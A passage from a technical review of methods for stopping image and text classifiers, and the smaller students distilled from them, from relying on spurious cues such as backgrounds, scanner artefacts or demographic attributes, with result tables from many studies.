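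DEDIER reached 89.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 87.5% for Lee and Lee's DeTT and 84.9% for ordinary, unweighted distillation. On CelebA, DEDIER and DeTT were nearly equal, at 89.6% and 89.5%. The results for ordinary distillation are identical to Lee and Lee's, so they probably come from that paper. DEDIER's Waterbirds teacher had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than DeTT's (91.4% against 90.8%), which could explain a small part of DEDIER's lead. DEDIER's weakest Waterbirds group is now one where the background matches the bird, which suggests that the remaining errors there have little to do with the shortcut.

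Training needs no group labels, but the researchers use a validation set with group labels to choose settings and decide when to stop.

If the whole training set has group labels, a simpler method is available. Vilouras, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation*, run group DRO with the distillation loss in place of the usual cross-entropy. These are the Waterbirds results with a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student:

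| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, group DRO | 90.9% | 86.8% |
| Student-sized model, group DRO | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| Student, ordinary distillation | 95.2% | 78.0% |
| Student, group-robust distillation | 86.6% | 81.7% |

The new loss raised worst-group accuracy by 3.7 points but lowered average accuracy by 8.6. The ordinary student has higher average accuracy than its teacher, but its worst-group accuracy is 8.8 points lower. A student that relies on the background would show this pattern if the average gives most weight to bias-aligned images, as the average used by Sagawa and colleagues does.

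Vilouras and colleagues also classified heart scans from scanners that each supplied only two training patients per class. Accuracy rose from 55.8% to 62.8% for one scanner and from 64.2% to 66.5% for another. This is weak evidence, because the test sets contained only 6 and 16 patients and guessing gives 50%.

A robust loss can be used to train the teacher, the student, or both. *Robust Distillation for Worst-Class Performance* (Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) studies this choice for rare classes. *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation* (Kenfack, Aïvodji and Kahou, 2024) reports that earlier work found that using a robust loss for both teacher and student improved average and worst-group accuracy.

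### Choosing among several teachers

Kenfack and colleagues ask whether several teachers are better than one. Networks that vote on each answer often do better on rare groups than a single network, so a student trained on all their outputs might too. They trained ten ResNet-50 teachers, debiased them by last-layer retraining, and distilled them into a ResNet-18 using only the teachers' outputs. When they averaged those outputs, the student did clearly worse in the worst group than its teachers.

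Their method, AGRE-KD, uses a deliberately biased network as a warning signal. For each image, they compute the gradient that would move the student towards a given teacher's answer, g_t, and the gradient that would move it towards the biased network's answer, g_b. The teacher's weight for that image is

W_t = 1 − cos(g_t, g_b)

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose one teacher has a cosine of 0.8 and another has −0.2. Their weights are 0.2 and 1.2, so the second teacher has six times as much influence on what the student learns from the image. (One sentence in the paper describes the weighting the other way round, but the formula and the algorithm agree with each other.)

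These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased teacher | 90.9% | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| Student-sized model, last layer retrained | 86.7% | 88.9% | 76.5% |
| Student, teachers averaged | 82.9% | 83.4% | 75.0% |
| Student, AGRE-KD | 87.9% | 91.9% | 75.9% |

AGRE-KD improved on plain averaging by 5.0 points on Waterbirds and 8.5 on CelebA. Retraining the last layer of one small network (second row) is a more demanding comparison, since it requires no teacher. Averaging ten teachers did worse than this network on all three datasets. AGRE-KD did better than it on two, by margins close to the variation between runs.

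The student still depended somewhat on the background. When there were five teachers, their accuracy on landbirds was 1.2 points lower over water than over land. The gap was 9.4 points for the student trained on the averaged teachers and 6.8 points for the AGRE-KD student.

Most of the loss seems to come from the student's size. With a ResNet-50 as the student, plain averaging reached 90.2% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, almost the same as the teachers. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that students match their teachers better when the two are close in size.

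The weights can only shift influence from one teacher to another, so they help little when every teacher is biased. With only biased teachers, AGRE-KD reached 55.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 54.1% for a student-sized network with ordinary training. In groups of five that mixed biased and debiased teachers, one debiased teacher was enough for a clear improvement.

AGRE-KD needs no class or group labels during distillation, but Kenfack and colleagues debiased the teachers using half of each validation set, including its group labels.

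### Teaching the intermediate layers

A student can give the teacher's answer for the wrong reason, but this is harder when it is trained to match the teacher's hidden layers as well as its outputs. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) applies this method to medical images. One of its examples is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Many X-rays of it were taken after treatment and show a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain and then miss the disease in untreated patients.

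Their teacher is a specialist, a network trained on a small sample from which the researchers have excluded the shortcut. They attach a probe, a simple linear classifier, to each of several hidden layers in the teacher and the student. Each probe predicts the diagnosis from what its layer represents. The student then trains on the remaining, biased data with the loss

L = L_CE + Σ_i KL(student's probe i, teacher's probe i)

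The sum also includes the final outputs. The probes matter because a shortcut makes a network confident too early. When Boland and colleagues added faint noise to the X-rays of one class, the biased network was far too confident in its first layers. With a small square as the shortcut, the overconfidence appeared in later layers. A specialist that has never seen the shortcut is less confident at those depths, so the loss penalises the student for becoming confident too early.

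In the main experiments, the shortcut was perfectly correlated with the diagnosis in the student's training data and equally common in both classes at test time. The specialist had 20% of the original training data. The table gives AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5:

| Training | X-rays, noise | X-rays, fixed square | Skin, noise | Skin, fixed square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no shortcut in the data | 0.709 | 0.755 | 0.749 | 0.809 |
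| Ordinary, with shortcut | 0.489 | 0.533 | 0.521 | 0.600 |
| Specialist's final output only | 0.606 | 0.640 | 0.632 | 0.667 |
| Five intermediate layers as well | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.775 | 0.777 |

The hidden layers account for 42% to 62% of the recovery in AUROC, depending on the images and the shortcut. Boland and colleagues also compare the share of diseased patients the network detects when the shortcut agrees with the diagnosis and when it conflicts. For X-rays with a fixed square, the gap was 100 percentage points after ordinary training, 66 with the final output only, and 8 with five intermediate layers. But the output-only student also learned from hard labels at full weight, and those labels reward the shortcut on every image, so the experiment doesn't show how well that student would have done without them.

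The researchers also tested the penalty on early confidence without the teacher, pushing every probe towards equal probabilities for the two classes. For the fixed square on X-rays, the difference in detection rates was then 11 points, nearly as small as with the specialist, but AUROC was only 0.677. Discouraging early confidence seems to remove much of the bias by itself, and the specialist seems mainly to help the student learn the disease.

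The clean sample can be small. A specialist trained on 56 images, 5% of the skin data, still reduced the student's bias substantially, although more images helped. The sample can also come from another hospital. A specialist trained on about 400 X-rays from a different collection helped, but less than one trained on fewer images from the student's own collection.

How clean the sample must be depends on the shortcut. Boland and colleagues left the shortcut in a few of the specialist's positive images and none of its negative ones. A randomly placed square did little harm even when it appeared in 15% of the positives, while noise or a fixed square caused a noticeable loss in only 5%. Curators should therefore look first for the most obvious markings.

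In a less artificial test, the task was to detect simulated disease in three-dimensional brain scans, with a subtle change in the brain's shape as the shortcut. The shortcut had a prevalence of 65%, and the validation data had the same skew as the training data. The specialist significantly reduced the student's bias but didn't remove it.

The method also outperformed group DRO and JTT, but the researchers ran both with recommended settings and didn't tune them for these datasets. The comparison is weak because group DRO's performance depends heavily on those settings. The specialist itself would be a more useful baseline, but the main results don't include it. If the specialist does about as well as the student, the larger biased dataset adds little, and one could distill it directly into readable rules.

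### Why only some hidden-layer methods resist the shortcut

Matching hidden layers protected the student in Boland and colleagues' work, but Chormai and colleagues found that not every such method does so in their experiments on wading birds with digits in the corner. They tested output-only students and four methods that match hidden layers. Of the three older methods, one matches maps of where a layer is most active, and the other two match the layers' features more fully. The fourth, SubDistill, is a 2026 method developed by some of the same researchers.

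The table gives accuracy on test images with random digits. The percentages in the headings are the share of images with a digit, and guessing gives 20%:

| Teacher and student | Output only, 100% | Best older layer method, 100% | SubDistill, none | SubDistill, 50% | SubDistill, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and a smaller ResNet-18 | 45.6% | 61.6% | 93.6% | 91.7% | 86.4% |
| WideResNet-101 and MobileNetV4 | 32.0% | 30.7% | 96.8% | 92.7% | 66.9% |
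| ViT-B/16 and EfficientFormerV2 | 24.0% | 28.5% | 96.4% | 92.1% | 58.3% |

For two of the three pairs, the older layer methods were hardly better than matching the outputs alone. SubDistill did far better on these two, but it still lost 30 points on one and 38 on the other when every image had a digit on it.

SubDistill selects the part of the teacher that matters for the task. An ImageNet teacher represents a thousand classes, and the student needs only five birds. For each matched layer, the method measures how sensitive the five bird scores are to each activation. It then finds a small set of directions, U, that captures the activations most relevant to those scores. The student has to reproduce the teacher's activations a_T only along these directions:

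L_layer = ‖V(a_S − μ_S) − Uᵀ(a_T − μ_T)‖²

Here a_S is the student's activations, μ_S and μ_T are the student's and teacher's average activations, and V rotates the student's representation to align with the teacher's. The method also divides each layer's loss by the size of its target.

This probably works because the digit reveals the species but nothing about the individual bird. A student that reads only the digit can learn the average activations for flamingos, but not how a particular flamingo's activations differ from that average. If such differences make up 40% of the variation along U, a digit-only student can't reduce the loss below 40% of what it would get by always predicting the overall average. But a confident teacher's outputs may be almost the same for every flamingo, so a student could nearly match them using the digit alone.

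This can't be the whole explanation, because individual differences also appear in the features the older methods match. Those methods may use the student's limited capacity for features unrelated to the five birds. Chormai and colleagues attribute SubDistill's stability to closer alignment with the teacher, and their analysis of the hidden layers fits this. In the ResNet-18 pair, the output-only student grouped images mainly by digit, while the SubDistill student grouped them by bird.

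Some of SubDistill's advantage is unrelated to shortcuts, since it also beat output-only distillation by 3 to 7 points when there were no digits. SubDistill needs no labels for the shortcut, but in practice tuning it would require images without the skew, like the researchers' validation images.

### Hiding the shortcut from the teacher

Another approach is to remove the shortcut from the teacher's images and leave it in the student's. *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation* (Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi, 2024) tests this on COCO-on-Places, a dataset of objects pasted onto scenes. In the paper's version, the scene is associated with the object's class in every training image.

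One method replaces the backgrounds with random noise and trains the teacher on the result. During distillation, the teacher receives an object on noise while the student receives the same object in its original scene, so the scene can't influence the teacher's output. The teacher's accuracy falls from about 70% to about 15% on ordinary scenes, so it is of little use by itself, but the student learns to handle the original images.

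Bassi and colleagues go further and make the student match the teacher's explanations instead of its answers. An explanation here is a heatmap of how much each pixel contributed to the score for a class. They compute it by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the score and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If g_T and g_S are the teacher's and student's heatmaps, the loss is

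d = ‖g_T − g_S‖₁ / √(‖g_T‖₁ · ‖g_S‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. A student that uses the forest behind an object will have large values there that the teacher's heatmap lacks. The researchers average this loss over several resolutions, because fine heatmaps are noisy. Half the time they explain the teacher's top class, and otherwise a random other class, so the student also learns why the teacher rejects an answer. In this experiment, the student keeps a frozen copy of the teacher's last layer.

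| Training | Usual scenes | Unseen scenes | Misleading scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.4% | 20.6% | 9.8% |
| Teacher's outputs | 84.7% | 60.7% | 52.4% |
| Teacher's features | 80.3% | 68.1% | 65.2% |
| Teacher's LRP heatmaps | 73.6% | 71.0% | 69.2% |

(Misleading scenes come from the training categories but appear with the wrong objects. The teacher gets 71.4% on images with noise backgrounds.)

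The student did best when it matched the teacher's heatmaps, but matching the teacher's outputs was enough to get 72% of the total improvement. On misleading scenes, matching outputs raised accuracy by 42.6 points, and matching heatmaps instead raised it by another 16.8. Some of the gain from matching outputs may reflect better training in general, since the student trained that way also did 11 points better on the usual scenes.

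This result seems to conflict with Chormai and colleagues', where output-only students nearly collapsed when every image carried the cue. The teachers' confidence may explain the difference. The ImageNet teachers classified the wading birds correctly at least 97% of the time, while this teacher is correct on only 71% of images. An uncertain teacher's probabilities vary more from one object to the next, and a background that indicates only the class can't predict this variation, so the student has to use the object. Neither study tests this explanation, and the images and networks also differ.

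Heatmaps helped unevenly on Bassi and colleagues' other datasets, where the teacher was already robust and saw the same images as the student. On handwritten digits whose colour indicated the class, the heatmap student scored 98.3% when the researchers switched the colours, compared with 87.3% for the output student. A lower learning rate made the output student much more dependent on colour but barely affected the heatmap student. On photographs of two dog breeds wearing different ties, the heatmap student scored 77.2% with the ties swapped and the output student 75.2%, a difference of two dogs if the test set had 101, as the reported percentages suggest.

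The type of heatmap also matters. With simple gradients instead of LRP, training on COCO-on-Places converged poorly, and accuracy on misleading scenes was below 17%.

Hiding the background requires object masks for the training images, made by a person or a segmentation network. Unlike metadata normalization, it requires nothing extra once the student is in use. But someone must know where the shortcut is, and replacing the background won't remove a tie on a dog or the contrast a scanner gives a whole image. All the shortcuts in these tests are artificial.

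### Editing images to expose the shortcut

Counterfactual knowledge distillation also changes the images, but uses the edited images to find out what the student relies on. Bender, Anders and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023). A counterfactual is an edited image that shows what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Suppose the student calls a duck on a lake a waterbird, but changes its answer to landbird when an edit replaces only the lake with trees. The student is using the background as a shortcut. The teacher, which can be a person, confirms that the bird is still a duck, and the method adds the edited image to the training data as a bias-conflicting example.

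Chormai and colleagues cite this work as an example of a user-in-the-loop method. They expect such methods to make distillation more robust but didn't include one in their comparison.

On Waterbirds, simple edits could remove the skew completely. If the transfer set contained every bird once on land and once on water, the background would match a perfect teacher's answer exactly half the time. With an automatic editor, the result depends on how precise the edits are. An editor that has learned from skewed images might change the bird along with the background, leaving the new example with the wrong label.

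The teacher's quality matters even more here than in ordinary distillation. A teacher that still uses the background might label the duck among trees a landbird, and the student would then learn the shortcut that the edited image was supposed to remove.

### Which methods can a readable student use?

Hidden-layer matching and AGRE-KD can't be applied directly to a decision tree, or to a rule set that a search algorithm builds from concepts, because these students have no hidden layers to match and no gradients to compare. Both can learn from weighted examples, however. For group-robust distillation, one could fit a tree, measure how often it disagrees with the teacher in each group, raise the weights of the groups where it disagrees most often, and fit it again.

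A concept model has two parts, a network that predicts the concepts and a readable rule that uses them. Matching the student's hidden layers to the teacher's could stop the network from using the background to predict "webbed feet". The matching has to happen while the network is training, so in Ghosh and colleagues' procedure it would have to come before they freeze the feature extractor. It also doesn't protect the rule, which can still use an explicit "forest" concept if that improves its fit on the transfer set.

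Hiding the background from the teacher works for any student that learns from the teacher's outputs, but it is a problem for students that build their concepts from the teacher's features. Bassi and colleagues' teacher fails on ordinary scenes, so its features for those scenes may be useless too. Such a student would need a separate concept predictor that works on the original images.

None of the studies above tested these methods on readable students, so the judgements in the last two columns of this table are inferred from how each method works.

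| Method | What someone must supply | Tree or searched rule set | Concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early readouts | Group labels for validation | Only with weights from a separate neural network | Yes, if the concept network trains during distillation |
| Group-robust distillation | Group labels for all training images | Yes, by refitting with new weights | Yes |
| AGRE-KD | Several teachers, at least one debiased, and a biased network | No, because it needs the student's gradients | Yes, if the student trains by gradients |
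| Specialist teacher at hidden layers | A small sample without the shortcut | No | Only for the concept network |
| SubDistill | A robust teacher, and images without the skew for tuning | No | Only for the concept network |
| Heatmap matching | A robust teacher, or images with the shortcut removed | No, because the loss needs differentiable heatmaps | Possibly, if pixel heatmaps can pass through both parts |
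| Outputs from a teacher that sees cleaned images | Object masks for the training images | Yes | Yes, with a separate concept predictor |
| Edited images in the transfer set | An image editor, and a person or robust teacher to label the results | Yes, after predicting the concepts again | Yes |

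## Does removing a confound restore performance when the cue changes?

These methods are all meant to produce a model that still works when the shortcut stops being reliable. Researchers test for this in different ways, and a model can pass one test but fail another. Some compare accuracy across known groups, such as waterbirds on land and on water. Others remove the cue, randomize it or reverse its correlation with the label. A few test the model on data from a new hospital or image collection, which may contain cues that nobody has identified.

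Equal accuracy across groups can still be low accuracy, such as 70% in every group. When only the proportions of the groups change, overall accuracy can be calculated from the accuracy in each group. Suppose a model is right on 98% of bias-aligned images and 60% of bias-conflicting ones. Its accuracy is 96.1% when 95% of the images are bias-aligned, 79% when half of them are, and 61.9% when only 5% are. But this calculation doesn't work for a bird on a blank background, which belongs to none of the four groups, or for a new hospital, where the images may look different.

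### Reversing the cue in medical images

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks on three tasks, each with a known confound. The first was to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with line thickness as the confound. The second was to detect pleural effusion on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confound. The third was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) on eye scans, with an artificial filter that imitates scanner noise as the confound.

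The training images were selected so that the confound matched the label in 95% of cases. In one test set, the confound and the label were uncorrelated. In another, the training correlation was reversed, so that 95% of the images had combinations that were rare in training.

The simplest remedy, rebalancing, shows the network the rare combinations more often. Adversarial training adds a second classifier that tries to predict the confound from the network's features, and trains the network to make that classifier fail. The remaining methods split the features into one part for the diagnosis, z₁, and another for the confound, z₂. They then penalise a measure D of the dependence between the two:

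L = L_class + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

L_class is the average classification loss for the label and the confound, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers tried three versions of D: distance correlation, an estimate of mutual information, and maximum mean discrepancy. The table gives the average AUROC over five training runs, as a percentage, so guessing gives 50%:

| Training | Digits, random cue | Digits, reversed | X-rays, random cue | X-rays, reversed | Eye scans, random cue | Eye scans, reversed |
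|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95 | 88 | 79 | 46 | 92 | 74 |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 97 | 88 | 84 | 96 | 90 |
| Adversarial | 97 | 96 | 83 | 64 | 97 | 93 |
| Distance correlation | 96 | 92 | 79 | 49 | 95 | 88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 98 | 98 | 88 | 85 | 99 | 98 |
| Mutual information | 96 | 98 | 88 | 85 | 97 | 97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 96 | 91 | 74 | 49 | 94 | 82 |

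With the cue reversed, the ordinary X-ray network did slightly worse than guessing, and rebalancing alone brought it back to 84%. Müller and Berens favour combining rebalancing with distance correlation, but this beats plain rebalancing by a clear margin only on the eye scans, where the rebalancing results had a standard deviation of 9 points across runs.

Distance correlation without rebalancing hardly helped on the X-rays. One likely reason is that the diagnosis and the patient's sex are correlated in the skewed training data. Features that perfectly predict the diagnosis therefore can't be independent of features that perfectly predict sex, so the penalty discourages accurate predictions. But mutual information did well without rebalancing, so this can't be the whole explanation.

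The paper's formula for maximum mean discrepancy measures whether z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution, not whether they are independent. Two copies of the same features would score about zero, although they are completely dependent. This may explain the measure's poor results better than the researchers' suggestion that it is sensitive to how the features are distributed.

The eye scans also show that testing without a cue is different from testing with the cue reversed. The original test scans don't have the filter, and every method, including ordinary training, scored an AUROC of 98% or 99% on them. But AUROC depends only on how the network ranks the scans. If the filter raises a scan's score for drusen, removing it from every scan lowers all the scores and can leave the ranking unchanged. More diseased scans could then fall below the diagnostic threshold, so the ordinarily trained network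 might still miss more disease in a clinic without the filter.

The benefit of removing the confound depended on how often it matched the label in training. On digits, no method gained much until the two matched in more than 85% of cases. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points on the reversed test. On the eye scans, gains appeared at around 90% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%.

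After rebalancing, AUROC with the cue reversed rose from 88% to 97%, but the digit features z₁ still contained information about the confound. A simple nearest-neighbour classifier could predict line thickness from them with 84% accuracy, compared with 80% after ordinary training. The rebalanced network apparently gave thickness little weight, but a student that builds its concepts from those features could start using it again.

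The benchmark may exaggerate how much an ordinary classifier relies on a confound, because all the networks except the adversarial ones also learned to predict the confound as a separate task. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the results don't show how well the networks would perform at another hospital.

### Finding and correcting shortcuts in medical models

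Müller and Berens knew the confound in advance. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) first look for shortcuts in trained networks. They cluster images by which parts of the picture, or which internal features, contributed most to the prediction. A person then inspects unusual clusters, such as skin photographs in which the network relies on a ruler.

From a few such images, they fit a direction h in the network's features that separates images with the artefact from those without it. They can then rank all the other images by

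s(x) = hᵀa(x)

where a(x) is the list of the image's activations in one layer. High scores also revealed artefacts that the existing labels had missed. The choice of layer matters. For pacemakers in chest X-rays, the ranking had an AUROC of 0.98 with a late layer of one network but only 0.70 with an early one. A very common shortcut can also escape the search for unusual clusters. When the researchers added noise to half of the heart recordings showing one condition, the affected recordings formed a clear group but didn't stand out as unusual.

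To measure the damage, they added artefacts to training images of one class, and then tested the networks on clean images and on images of every class with the artefact. One correction removes the activations along h, but only when the artefact seems to be present. These are accuracies for a ResNet-50, with the uncorrected figures taken from the training summary in the paper's appendix:

| Network | Endoscopy, clean | Endoscopy, with timestamp | X-rays, clean | X-rays, brightened |
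|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 97% | 60% | 81% | 42% |
| Corrected when the artefact seems present | 97% | 92% | 81% | 76% |

The correction recovered most of the lost accuracy on both tasks. It worked less well on skin photographs with a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, where accuracy was 60%, compared with 87% on clean images.

Removing the same direction from every image did more harm, leaving accuracy on clean images at only 83% for endoscopy and 72% for X-rays. Pahde and colleagues call such losses collateral damage, because the direction also carries some valid information. They found that retraining the network with a penalty on using the direction worked best for ResNet-50, and brought accuracy with the artefact close to accuracy on clean images. Unlike editing a finished network, retraining lets the network learn something else in place of the shortcut.

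### What the network knows apart from the shortcut

A small example shows why removal succeeds in some networks and fails in others. Let e be the medical evidence in an image and c the cue, each +1 for disease and −1 for health. The evidence is right on 90% of images, whatever the cue is, and the cue is right on 95% of the training images. Three networks use these as follows:

- Network A computes 2e + 3c from two separate features.
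- Network B computes 3c and has never learned the evidence.
- Network C also computes 2e + 3c, but a single unit carries both.

All three give the same answer to every image, because the cue outweighs the evidence whenever they conflict. No accuracy test on ordinary images could tell them apart. The differences appear only after someone switches off the feature that carries the cue:

| Network | Cue as in training | Random cue | Reversed cue |
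|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C before removal | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| A after removal | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B after removal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C after removal | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Removing the confound helps network A because the network had also learned the evidence, which the cue had outweighed. Last-layer retraining on Waterbirds works for the same reason. Even when removal helps, accuracy falls from 95% to 90% wherever the cue is still reliable.

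Network B needs new training on data where the cue doesn't predict the answer. In Müller and Berens' benchmark, rebalancing could provide such data because 5% of the training images were exceptions.

In network C, switching off the unit destroys the evidence along with the cue, but someone who knows c for each image could subtract 3c and recover the 90%. Real networks probably lie between A and C, so an edit removes part of the evidence. That would fit the drop in accuracy on clean images when Pahde and colleagues removed the artefact direction from all of them.

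### When removal lowers accuracy

A cue can also make up for evidence that a model can't learn to use because it has too little training data. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this with linear models. Suppose the true rule is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the cue is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2.

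Many rules fit this example, and training selects the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Without the cue, that rule is y = 2z₁, which gives z₂ no weight. With the cue, it is y = z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂, so z₂ gets a weight of α even though it never varied in the training data. If α = 2, the model with the cue is exactly right, and removing the cue makes it worse. If α = −2, the model with the cue has twice the error on z₂ that the model without it has, so removing the cue helps.

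The general result is that the effect of removing a cue depends on how the cue and the true rule are related in the directions the training data leave out. Removal therefore may not help, even when the data are balanced so that the cue and the label are uncorrelated. More data does reduce the difference. On images of paired digits, the gap between models with and without the cue shrank as the training set grew.

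They also trained small networks on 1,000 celebrity photographs to predict whether someone was wearing lipstick, with a label for earrings as the cue. Removing the cue means withholding this label, but the earrings may still be visible in the photograph.

| Group | Share of data | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
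| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the confound lowered average accuracy by a point on data like the training set, but only because groups where the cue is right are more common there. If the four groups were equally large, the removal would raise average accuracy from 73.3% to 77.6%.

The effects were also uneven when a model classified comments as toxic or not, with 17 identity terms as the cue. Hiding the terms lowered overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. It made the model 19 points more accurate on harmless comments containing "gay" and 40 points less accurate on toxic ones. Some of the lost accuracy had come from matching biased labels, since annotators had marked "username is gay" as toxic. But Khani and Liang also found comments that would be toxic about some identities but not others, and hiding the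 term in these removes information the model needs to classify them.

### Another shortcut can take over

Medical images often contain several cues to the same label. Müller and Berens cite a study by DeGrave and colleagues (2021) on detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Almost all the positive cases in a widely used dataset came from one source, so markers, annotations and image borders could all reveal the label. A network that can no longer use one of these cues may rely on the others.

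Khani and Liang's linear models show how this happens. Let y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, with two cues, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃, and one training example in which only z₁ differs from zero. With both cues, each gets a weight of 2/3. Removing s₂ raises the weight of s₁ to 1. The model's implied weight for z₂ then moves from −2 to −3, further from the true value of 2, while its implied weight for z₃ improves from −2 to 0. Whether the removal helps depends on which feature matters more in the test data.

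The effect was small in the lipstick experiment. When they removed hair colour as a second cue, accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. (The table's row labels mention necklaces instead of earrings, but the figures for the second model match the earrings model above exactly.)

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) showed that mitigating one shortcut increases dependence on others, according to *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models. Testing only the removed cue would miss this increase. The survey lists measuring how shortcuts influence each other as an open problem, which is harder when some of them are unknown.

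### Correction can put the confound back

Regressing out a confound can also add information about it. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) shows this for the standard linear method, which metadata normalization adapts for neural networks.

Suppose a yes-or-no symptom is present in 50% of patients at one clinic and 52% at another. Regressing out the clinic subtracts 0.50 from every value at the first and 0.52 at the second, leaving values of −0.50 and 0.50 at the first clinic and −0.52 and 0.48 at the second. Both averages are zero, so a linear model can't separate the clinics, but a decision tree can identify every patient's clinic with three splits because no value occurs at both.

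In the most extreme test, Hamdan and colleagues used the prediction target itself as the confound. Removing it should make prediction harder, and with logistic regression it did. But decision trees became more accurate on eight of ten standard datasets, and random forests and small neural networks on seven. To check that the removal wasn't revealing real information in the features, they shuffled the features first, which destroyed any relation to the target. On data about bank customers, a small tree had an AUROC of 0.48 with the shuffled features and 0.99 after they regressed out the target.

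Leakage is a particular problem for interpretable students because it can make a tree look simpler. On a heart disease dataset, a tree trained on two binary features had 117 nodes and an AUROC of 0.74. Regressing out the target produced a tree with 5 nodes and an AUROC of 0.99. A person comparing the two would probably prefer the smaller, seemingly more accurate tree, even though it depended on tiny differences left by the correction.

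Weaker and more realistic confounds can leak too. Hamdan and colleagues tried to recognise attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 speech features in 126 people. Regressing out age, sex, education and depression raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. When they regressed out only depression, it reached 0.91, and it was still 0.84 when they shuffled the speech features first. The model was therefore largely recognising depression, and would probably do badly in a clinic where ADHD and depression are less closely related.

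A later study, *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025), reports a similar pattern. Removing sex, age and education slightly improved predictions from speech. The researchers had expected removal to make predictions worse, and they conclude that it leaked information about these variables. The differences were small, so this is weaker evidence than the shuffling tests.

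Shuffling can reveal leakage but can't rule it out, because some forms depend on how the features and the confound vary together. For a student with yes-or-no concepts, rounding the concept values after the regression would erase differences like that between 0.48 and 0.50, while rounding them before it would create the conditions for the leak.

### Fair at one hospital and unfair at the next

A correction that works at one hospital may not work at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the demographic attribute, the training method and its settings. They then tested the networks on X-rays from other collections, including ones from Spain and Vietnam.

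They measured fairness mainly as the difference between groups in the share of ill patients that a network misses. For an enlarged heart, this gap was about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100 in ordinary networks. Group DRO and adversarial training could close the gap on the Boston data while keeping a similar overall AUROC. Fairer networks were sometimes worse in other ways, such as having larger differences between groups in how well the predicted probabilities matched the actual rates of disease.

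Networks that performed better overall in Boston also tended to perform better elsewhere, but this wasn't consistently true of fairness. For effusion and age, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at other sites. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in another 3. Fairness in Boston is therefore an unreliable guide for choosing a network that will be fair elsewhere. But because these correlations compare different networks, they don't show that correcting a particular network makes it less fair elsewhere.

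Yang and colleagues found that networks whose features contained less demographic information were often the fairest at new sites. If the same applies to other confounds, the information about line thickness that remained in Müller and Berens' rebalanced networks is a concern, even though the networks' performance had recovered.

Larger and more general models still show demographic bias. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that a leading chest X-ray model missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients across five international datasets, with larger disparities than those of board-certified radiologists. The study examined a general-purpose model, so it doesn't test whether a correction for demographic shortcuts would transfer.

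### How much of this applies to a distilled student?

Most of this evidence is about models that could serve as teachers. Müller and Berens, Pahde and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all measure the corrected networks themselves. Hamdan and colleagues include readable trees, but those learn from the data, not from a teacher.

Khani and Liang come closest to testing a student. They use a model that relies on the cue to label a large set of new examples, then train a second model on those labels and the original ones, without giving it the cue. This is distillation from a biased teacher to a student without direct access to the cue.

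In the linear case of their theory, the cue is a function of the other features, so with enough unlabelled data the student learns to reconstruct the cue. It then gives the same answers as the teacher on ordinary data, including the same mistakes in every group. Changing only the cue has no effect on the student, so it would pass a swap test while keeping the teacher's bias.

The students in their experiments fell between a full copy of the teacher's bias and none:

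| Accuracy | Teacher, with the cue | Model without the cue or a teacher | Student, without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick, all | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Lipstick, people with earrings only | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Paired digits, all | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Paired digits, where the two differ | 53.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
| Toxic comments, all | 90.1% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

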